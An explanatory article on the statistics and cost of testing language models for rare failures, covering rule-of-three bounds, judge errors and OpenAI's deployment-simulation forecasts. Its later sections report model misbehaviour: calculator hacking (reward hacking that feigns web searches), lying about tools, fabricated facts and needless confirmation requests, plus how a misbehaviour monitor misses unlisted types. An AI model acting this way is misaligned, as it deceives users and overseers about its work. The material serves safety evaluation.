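# The testing effort needed to find rare AI model failures before release

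## What is a rare failure, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A rare failure is a harmful or unwanted response that a language model produces so seldom that a test of ordinary size will probably miss it, although users will still meet it after release. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from more and less likely continuations. The same question can therefore get a refusal one time and a dangerous answer another. Developers test a model before release by asking it questions and checking the responses, but the public will ask far more questions in a single day than such a test contains, often a million times as many or more.

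### The mismatch of scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, is at the low end of that range. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five models on 313 of its queries in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

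ChatGPT received about one billion prompts a day in December 2024 and about 2.5 billion by the following summer, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. In August 2025 OpenAI said that daily ChatGPT messages had passed three billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer daily count, though use has certainly grown. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and 1.2 billion by late September 2026, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports. If each user still sent as many messages as in 2025, the total would now be a little above five billion a day. That guess could be too low, because OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It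 could also be too high, because some 200 million of the current users arrived only in the last two months, so three billion is the safer number to use in calculations.

This figure covers every model that ChatGPT offers, so any one model accounts for only part of it. But it leaves out software that calls OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI counted more than 15 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute from such software in 2026.

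ChatGPT users sent roughly 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At that rate, a test of 1,000 queries covers about a thirtieth of a second of use, and a test of a million, far larger than usual, covers about 35 seconds.

### Queries, rollouts and judges

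A query is one input to the model, including any earlier turns of the conversation. A rollout is one response to a query, or one exchange of several turns, sampled from the model under test (the target model). Testers measure the size of a test in rollouts because generating and checking each one takes computing time.

A judge, usually a second language model or a classifier, labels each rollout as a failure or not. The label depends on choices that are easy to overlook. The StrongREJECT judge gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful at 0.75 or above. A cut-off of 0.5 would give the same failure rate or a higher one. For one of their measures of dangerous chemical instructions, Jones and colleagues check only whether a telltale keyword appears anywhere in the output. This takes little compute, but it would also count a response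 that names the ingredient to warn against it.

Errors of this sort matter little when failures are common, but they can far outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless rollout in a thousand, and the model fails once in a million. A million rollouts will then yield about a thousand false alarms and, on average, one true failure. Someone has to recheck the flagged rollouts, by hand or with a better judge, before relying on the count.

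A query distribution is the mix of queries a test draws from, including how often each kind appears. A failure rate is the share of rollouts that show a given failure, and it is meaningful only for a specified query distribution. The same model may fail on one in a hundred requests for poison recipes and on one in a hundred million messages from the general public.

The way people use a model also changes over time. After the release of an image generator in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages that concern images and other media rose to 7.8% worldwide, and to more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A test set built from the previous winter's conversations would contain too few of these messages. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test, a trial release to a limited group, can partly correct a mismatch between test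 and use, but not one that develops later. They then assume that test queries and user queries come from the same distribution. Even under this assumption, which favors the tester, a small test can miss failures that a large deployment will produce, simply because the deployment handles many more queries.

### Few bad queries, or few bad answers

A failure may be rare because very few queries trigger it. Suppose a model always gives the wrong dose of one uncommon medicine when the user writes its name in a regional spelling, and one query in ten million asks for the dose this way. A test of a few thousand queries will almost certainly not include such a query.

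In other cases, any tester would think to include the query, but the model gives a bad answer only once in thousands of attempts. For example, one StrongREJECT query asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. A model with safety training may refuse this so often that a tester who asks once, or ten times, sees nothing wrong. For some queries in the benchmark, Angell and colleagues saw a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples.

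The two cases differ in their elicitation probability, which Jones and colleagues define as the probability that one fixed query produces the failure in a single sampled output. It is at or near 1 for the medicine query and 0.0001 for a query that fails once in 10,000 answers. Testers can estimate it by sampling the same query many times and taking the fraction of outputs that the judge marks as failures. The failure rate under a query distribution is the average elicitation probability of its queries, weighted by how often each occurs.

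Two models can have the same average failure rate but differ greatly in how likely a test is to catch a failure. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query, while another always fails on one query in a million and never on any other. A tester runs 1,000 queries 1,000 times each, for a million rollouts in total. This test has a 63% chance of catching a failure in the first model, the same as if it had used a million different queries. For the second model, the chance is only about 0.1%, because the test catches the failure only if the 1,000 queries include one that always fails, and repeating the other queries doesn't help.

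Ordinary tests tend to make the opposite mistake and hardly repeat queries at all. Angell and colleagues point out that existing evaluations mostly look for a wide range of inputs and take only one or a few outputs from each. Some tests also use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Repeating a query then produces the same answer every time, so these tests will normally never reveal an answer with a probability of one in 10,000. Users will eventually receive that answer, because the responses they get usually do involve chance.

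### How many failures to expect

If a model has failure rate p and answers n queries, the expected number of failures is n × p. The model gets through one query without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent queries with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model's failure rate is one in a million and a service answers a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 63%. About 37% of days will have no failures, 37% will have exactly one, and 26% will have two or more, which brings the average to one. Over a week, the expected number is seven, and the chance of no failures is below 0.1%.

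Angell and colleagues use this same case, and in a footnote they approximate the chance of at least one failure as n × p, which here equals 1. This approximation works well when n × p is far below one, but here it gives 100% when the actual chance is 63%. Their statement that such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average is still correct, because it concerns the expected number of failures.

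The same two formulas apply to the test and the deployment. In the last column of the table, n is the three billion messages sent per day in August 2025.

| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 rollouts contain a failure | Chance that 1 million rollouts contain a failure | Expected failures in 3 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
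| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3 |

A test of one million rollouts would miss, about nine times in ten, a failure that occurs at a rate of one in ten million. About 300 users a day would then encounter that failure.

When the elicitation probability of each query is known, a more detailed version of the formula gives what Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the elicitation probability of one query and the model answers each query once. For 1,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also define a behavior frequency, which counts only queries that fail more often than a set threshold. It would be zero here for any threshold above one in a thousand.

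Both versions treat queries as independent draws, but real users copy one another. If a jailbreak (a wording designed to get past a model's refusals) spreads on a forum, the failures it causes will come in clusters. For a given average rate, clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes both quiet days and very bad days more frequent. Attackers who learn from each refusal are a worse problem, because they raise the rate itself by shifting the distribution towards queries that work. The misuse experiments of Jones and colleagues don't include such attackers.

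### Three jobs for a test

How much testing is enough depends on what the tester wants to know, and people use "test" for at least three different tasks.

The least demanding goal is to find one example of the failure. The tester can stop at the first one, however unrepresentative the query that produced it. If the failure occurs with probability p per rollout on ordinary queries, finding it takes 1/p rollouts on average, or a million for a one-in-a-million failure. A tester with a good idea of where to look may need a tiny fraction of that. Jones and colleagues observe that even a single failure can be catastrophic for high-stakes behaviour, so one example may be enough for a developer to hold back a release and repair the model.

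Estimating a failure rate takes more testing than finding a single failure, because one failure is weak evidence of how often it happens. A tester who sees one failure in a million rollouts cannot tell whether the true rate is one in a million or three in a million. Reducing the typical error to around 10% would take about a hundred observed failures, or about a hundred million ordinary rollouts if the true rate is one in a million. The queries must also represent real use, or the tester must know how much they differ from it and correct for the difference. Developers need a rate when a small number of failures is tolerable, or when they want to know whether a new model is worse than the old one.

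The remaining task is to rule out failure rates above some limit. The number of rollouts needed, all without a failure, is a few times the reciprocal of the limit, so a limit of one in a million requires a few million. This number is the same however safe the model really is, and the test can end early only if the model fails. The limit should in turn depend on the traffic. A developer who wants fewer than one expected failure in a day of three billion queries has to rule out rates above one in three billion, which by plain sampling would take several days' worth of ChatGPT's entire traffic.

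### Sampling widely or searching

Sampling at deployment scale means drawing about as many rollouts on representative queries as the model will produce in use. In principle, it can do all three jobs without anyone guessing in advance which queries are dangerous, as long as the judge recognises the failure when it appears. But each rollout costs roughly as much as answering a user's query, plus the cost of judging it, and nearly all rollouts will be harmless. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short article that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a jailbreak that seems ineffective after thousands of attempts in testing but succeeds after about a million in use, so discovering it by sampling would take about a million attempts.

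Targeted search finds failures in far fewer rollouts than testing on representative queries, but its queries are very unlike ordinary use. The tester, or a language model working on the tester's behalf, chooses queries that seem likely to cause a failure. In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write queries designed to extract instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and they sampled 100,000 queries from each prompt. The share of failures among such queries is a rate per attack. To get a rate per user message, a developer must multiply it by the share of messages that are attacks of this kind, which the search does not measure. If one attack in a hundred succeeds and one message in a million is such an attack, the rate in use is one in a hundred million, or 30 failures in three billion messages.

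A search also covers only what the searcher thinks to look for. No number of queries about chlorine gas would have revealed the misspelt medicine, but a large enough sample of real conversations would have.

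## How many random samples are needed?

The formula for the chance of at least one failure can be used to calculate how large a random sample must be to turn up the misspelt medicine. The calculation assumes plain sampling, in which the tester runs each representative query once on the unmodified model and counts the failures.

### Ruling out a failure rate

If a model's true failure rate is p, a test of N rollouts has a probability of (1 − p)^N of finding no failures. When a test finds none, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which that probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, N is about 3/p. A test of N rollouts that finds no failures therefore bounds the rate at about 3/N. This bound is the test's detection threshold, the lowest failure rate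 it can detect with 95% confidence. The next section gives the threshold OpenAI uses.

Statisticians know this result as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who may mistake a complication rate of zero for an absence of risk. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and applies it to samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has lost no patient in 100 operations can claim only that the risk of death is below about 3%. By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million rollouts without a failure.

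At 95% confidence, a model that fails exactly once in a million would still pass a test of three million samples about one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95% probability of being safe, since that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%, so a test only a little over twice as long cuts the chance of passing a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate from one in twenty to one in a thousand.

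Good models can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is one in five million, well below the limit of one in a million, a test of three million rollouts will contain at least one failure 45% of the time. The developer can make good models less likely to fail by allowing a few failures and running more rollouts. With two failures in N rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.3/N, so a test that allows two failures needs 6.3 million rollouts to keep the same limit. The same model would then pass 87% of the time. The tester has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance, because raising it after each failure would let almost any model pass.

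### Measuring a failure rate

Across repeated tests of N rollouts with failure rate p, the number of failures has a mean of Np and a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), which is very nearly √(Np) when failures are rare. Dividing by Np gives the relative standard error of the estimated rate, 1/√(Np). Precision therefore depends only on the expected number of failures. With 100 expected failures, the relative standard error is 10%, and reducing it to 5% requires 400.

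The earlier figure of 100 million rollouts for a rate of one in a million comes from this calculation. Kim, Gu and colleagues, who study "five-nines" reliability (99.999% of answers correct), use the same calculation for a rate of one in 100,000 and get 10 million. With a standard error of 10%, about two-thirds of such tests would give an estimate within 10% of the true rate, and 95% would give one within 20%. Getting within 10% in 95% of tests would require 384 failures.

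| Failure rate | Clean rollouts that rule it out (95% confidence) | Rollouts that measure it with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

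### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers in other fields faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a computer runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. But a test that reliably distinguishes this computer from one ten times worse must run until the third failure, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

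Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which testers repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. According to the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of running time. A developer who retrains a language model after each failure has a similar problem, because failure-free rollouts from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

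For cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They gave three mileages for a self-driving fleet:

- 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.
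- 8.8 billion miles would measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, which would take the same cars 400 years.
- 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, would give an 80% chance of proving that the fleet is safer, if its death rate were really 20% lower.

Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone and would also need simulation, accelerated tests and pilot schemes. Road testing was practical for more common events such as injuries, for which 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving, would be enough.

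The last of the three mileages matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known exactly, which they admit is optimistic, but a developer has to measure the old model's failure rate too. Detecting a 20% improvement on a rate of one in a million, with the same confidence and the same 80% chance of success, takes roughly 280 million rollouts from each model.

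Aviation engineers never found a way to demonstrate very low failure rates without a very large amount of testing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also notes that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once instead of waiting for a flight or a drive to finish. At the rate ChatGPT answered messages in mid-2025, three million rollouts would take under two minutes and 100 million about an hour, so the obstacle to testing a chatbot is mostly money.

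### What the rollouts cost

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a cost of $0.95 for 225 short queries with 50 rollouts each, which comes to about $84 per million rollouts. Each rollout used about 900 tokens, and judging it used another 900. At that price, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million costs around $250, and measuring it costs $8,400.

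These prices are for small models, which cost less than five cents per million tokens. If a larger model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the same short exchange costs about one cent, excluding the cost of judging it. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would then cost about $30,000, and measuring it would cost about $1 million. For a rate of one in a billion, the costs would be $30 million and $1 billion.

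Agentic rollouts, in which the model works through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, cost far more. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript has 50,000 tokens. A model that rereads the whole transcript at every step processes about 1.3 million tokens, roughly 1,400 times as many as in Broadwater's short exchange. Providers can lower the cost by storing and reusing much of this computation, but the judge must still process the 50,000-token transcript. At an assumed price of $1 per rollout, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would cost $3 million, and measuring that rate would cost $100 million.

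An operator may be able to accept a higher failure rate per task for agents than per message for chatbots, because agents handle fewer tasks than chatbots do messages. Butler and Finelli made the equivalent calculation for software. They multiplied the time per input by the number of inputs in a mission, then divided by the permitted chance of failure to get the expected test time. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten a second. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, which cancels much of the saving.

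For language models, the gain disappears if the developer's goal is fewer than one expected failure a day. By the rule of three, the test then needs three days' worth of the service's traffic, whether the rollouts are one-line answers or long tasks. It costs about as much as running the service for three days, plus the cost of judging the rollouts.

### Many queries or many repeats

The earlier example of 1,000 queries run 1,000 times each covered two extreme kinds of failure. The table below adds a third kind between them and compares three ways to divide a million rollouts. All three models have an average failure rate of one in a million. Each entry is the chance that the test contains at least one failure.

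| Division of the test | Every query fails once in a million | One query in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 | One query in a million always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 queries, once each | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 queries, 100 times each | 63% | 61% | 1% |
| 100 queries, 10,000 times each | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |

When queries are randomly sampled from real use, repeating a query never gives a better chance of catching a failure than testing a new one. A second failure on the same query adds nothing to detection, while a new query may be another that is prone to failure. Repeating works equally well if every query has the same small risk of failure, but a tester can seldom know that in advance.

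For a fixed total number of rollouts, an estimated rate is more precise when the test uses more queries and fewer repeats of each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance in test results into variance between queries, B, and variance between answers to the same query, W. With M queries and K rollouts of each, the variance of the estimated average is B/M + W/(MK). If the total, MK, is fixed, increasing K reduces M, so the first term grows and the second stays the same.

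Wang nevertheless recommends repeats for comparing two models on the same benchmark questions. In that comparison, the differences between questions largely cancel out, and the randomness of individual answers is usually the larger source of noise. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 164 questions, so a tester who wants more data has to repeat them. Comparing models question by question and averaging repeated answers cuts the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Right and wrong answers are both common in such tests of ability. But when a failure depends on one unusual spelling, all the variation is between queries, and repeating the same queries can't reduce it.

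When a tester runs the same query many times, the rollouts don't all count as independent evidence. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group, such as rollouts of one query. These errors can be more than three times as large as those calculated by treating every result as independent, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations. If the error is three times as large, a million rollouts carry only as much information as about 110,000 independent ones. The rule of three also assumes independent samples. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 queries 1,000 times each and sees no failures. If any query could cause the failure, the test rules out an average rate above three in a million. If certain queries always cause it, the test rules out only triggers that make up more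 than about three in a thousand queries.

Repeated sampling is useful when the tester already has the right query and wants to know how often the model fails on it. For example, if a model refuses a request for a phishing email 30,000 times in a row, the tester can rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of repeats sets the smallest failure probability the tester can detect. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n samples per problem, its sampling method will probably show any success rate below 1/n as zero. The paper drew at least 16,384 samples for each mathematics problem, then continued until it had 10 successes or 32,768 samples. Ten successes give a relative standard error of about 32% in the estimated success rate.

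Broadwater argues that ordinary safety tests repeat each request too few times. He tested four models on 90 harmful or risky requests from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. The shallow test ran each request three times and the deep test 100 times, both at temperature zero, which should amount to greedy decoding. Some requests that looked safe after three runs produced failures within 100, so even this setting did not make the answers fully repeatable. This is a fair argument for repeats, since a tester who wants to know which requests are completely safe can't rely on three runs.

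His larger claim is that deep testing separates models that shallow testing scores alike. Two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 in the shallow test, but failed on 19.5% and 7.8% of rollouts in the deep test. Depth alone cannot explain the gap, because running the same requests 100 times instead of three makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change the expected failure rate. Applying the shallow test's scoring to the deep test's labels gives Gemma about 0.88, six standard errors below its shallow-test score. Some other difference between the two tests, perhaps in the judging, must account for most of the gap.

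The failures in this experiment were also common. Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 repeats per request, which is plausible when several answers in a hundred are bad and the tester pools 90 requests. This finding doesn't help a tester looking for failures that occur once in a million answers, because 50 repeats of 90 requests would almost certainly produce none.

### The judge's mistakes

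Everything above assumes that the judge labels each rollout correctly. Even if the judge is ten times more accurate than in the earlier example, false alarms will far outnumber real failures. If it wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 10,000 and the model fails once in a million rollouts, a test of 10 million rollouts will produce about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms.

The number of false alarms varies by about 32 from one test to the next, three times the number of real failures, so the tester can't reliably count the real failures by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total flagged. Rechecking every flagged rollout by hand, at three minutes each, would take about 50 hours. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion rollouts, and the same judge would raise 300,000 false alarms, which would take 15,000 hours to recheck.

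A stronger and more expensive judge can do most of this second-stage checking, since it needs to read only the flagged rollouts. If it upholds one false alarm in a hundred, about 10 remain alongside the 10 real failures, and a person can read all 20 in an hour. This calculation assumes that the two judges' errors are independent, which is risky. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Two language models trained on similar text may well flag the same harmless answers by mistake, and the second judge would then remove fewer false alarms than expected.

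A second stage also can't recover failures that the first judge missed, and it may throw out some that the first judge caught. If the first judge catches 80% of failures and the second confirms 90% of those, together they find 72%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million then takes 4.2 million clean rollouts, compared with three million for a perfect judge.

Testers rarely know their judge's error rates this well. Broadwater checked 100 of 72,620 labels by hand. Even if all 100 had been right, the judge's error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which is more than the 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers that the judge labelled harmful. The definition of failure matters at least as much as the judge's errors. Gemma's failure rate was 5.4% when Broadwater counted only harmful answers and 19.5% when he added answers that gave no clear refusal.

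To show that a judge wrongly flags fewer than one harmless rollout in 10,000, a tester would have to check 30,000 harmless rollouts by hand and find none wrongly flagged. At three minutes each, that would take 1,500 hours. Rechecking every flagged rollout takes less work and makes the false-alarm rate unimportant. It doesn't find failures the judge missed, so those need a different check. The tester can plant known failures among the rollouts and count how many the judge flags. If the judge flags all of 30 planted failures, it could still be missing up to about one in ten, and that estimate holds only for failures that resemble the planted ones.

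## What does replaying real traffic through a new model find?

A developer that runs a chatbot has millions of representative queries in its logs. It can take recorded conversations, delete the old model's last answer from each, and have an unreleased model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). Of the published methods, it comes closest to testing at deployment scale.

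The researchers, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series. If each conversation is counted as one message, that equals about 45 seconds of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Williams, Raymond and Carroll had described a forerunner of this work in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025.

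### The five steps

1. The tester picks user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The paper calls this a prefix, and it serves as the query.
2. The new model answers each prefix once, in a copy of the system that serves real users.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for failure types that are not yet on the developer's list.
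4. The tester adds any new types to the list, fixes a judge prompt for each type, and counts. The share of answers that the judge flags is the forecast of the failure rate after release.
5. After release, the tester runs the same judges on the new model's real traffic. This shows whether the audit missed an important failure type, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecasts came.

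The prefixes are a random sample of real use, but they don't cover all of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business customers on the Enterprise plan, outside software that calls the models, and every conversation with an attached file. This test therefore can't find a failure that happens only when someone uploads a file, such as a spreadsheet.

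The method also regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it can miss failures that build up over several turns as users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. This result is reassuring about the common failures on the list, but it is little evidence about rare failures that need a long exchange.

### The detection threshold for new failure types

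Before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in it at or above a threshold rate. They set the threshold so that, in a sample of about 700,000 conversations, the total chance of missing one or more new types above it would be at most 5%. They assumed that there were at most 10 new types and that the audit would find any type with at least 10 cases in the sample.

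Dividing the 5% among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which the sample has a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than 10 cases:

P(Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10) = 0.005

When failures are rare, the probability that the sample contains fewer than 10 cases depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, 700,000 × θ. That probability is about 46% with 10 expected cases, 5% with 15.7, and 0.5% with 20. So θ is 20 ÷ 700,000, or 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, which is one in 35,000.

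By the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of this size would rule out rates above one in 233,000. The audit's threshold is almost seven times higher, mostly because the audit requires ten cases rather than one. A failure type just below the threshold could still occur about 86,000 times in three billion messages.

This threshold applies to an audit after release, because the 700,000 conversations were real traffic from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks of use. The simulation took its prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, and the paper lists about 200,000 of them. With that many simulated answers, 20 expected cases correspond to a rate of one in 10,000.

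OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, gives a much lower floor, stating that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and none 37% of the time. This may be a fair floor for counting failures that already have a judge, but an audit that needs ten cases to discover a new type of failure would almost never find one in such a sample.

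The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a failure type with ten or more cases. OpenAI tested something similar on its monitor for flagging misbehaviour by coding agents, and reported the results in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The monitor rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read those rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time.

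The researchers then removed the description of the relevant type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a failure nobody had thought of. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3, so most would probably not have reached a human reviewer.

These figures don't apply directly to the ChatGPT audit, which is a different system. But if that audit recognised only half of the cases and needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double to about one in 17,500.

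### Calculator hacking

The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new type across the four deployments, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers class this as reward hacking, so training had apparently rewarded the shortcut.

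The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which a tester with a fixed list of known failures would have had no reason to look for. This is a point in the method's favour, because a failure can be absent from the recorded conversations and still appear when the new model answers them.

The discovery of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 is also a single case, and the researchers already knew about the behaviour. According to OpenAI, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was easy to find. Finding it shows little about whether the audit can find failures with rates near one in 10,000. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

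### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. According to OpenAI, the median error across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true figure is 10. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

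The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
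| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but its rate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A developer comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, but it tripled. Chance can't explain the error, because in 200,000 answers the forecast corresponds to about three cases and the real rate to about 70.

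Williams and colleagues compared their deployment simulation forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real queries that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI relies on this set in its system cards, but it covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. Among these, there were 13 cases where a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

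This result is weaker than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the set predicted no change. Nine of the 13 changes came from earlier releases, whose outcomes the researchers could already have known. For GPT-5.4, the only model with blind forecasts, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of all four large changes, while Challenging Prompts correctly predicted two. Across all nine categories for that model, however, each method predicted the correct direction in seven.

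The other simple method is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Deployment simulation showed no overall gain over this method. Its forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average by the registered score, which measures how unlikely the real counts would be if the forecast were true.

Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8. Among the 9 categories that changed less, it had the smaller error in only 3. The first comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 categories. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a release decision, which is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

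The team made all its forecasts before seeing the results, but not all of them before the release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set did not beat either simple method by a statistically significant margin, but the second set did beat Challenging Prompts. The team later corrected errors in the data for both comparisons, which weakened this advantage (p = 0.047). Because the researchers made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the result as confirmation.

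A forecast can match the outcome even when both differ from the true failure rate, because both figures come from the same judge and share its mistakes. For example, the judge flagged only 3.7 answers per 100,000 for self-harm in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and most of those could be false alarms.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated system differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own post-release traffic. The prefixes are the same, so any gap between these answers and the model's real answers must come from the simulated system. To isolate the effect of older queries, they then compared GPT-5.4's answers to its own prefixes with its answers to GPT-5.2's prefixes.

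The simulated system caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the answers, which differed from the software used in production, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging for the method, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

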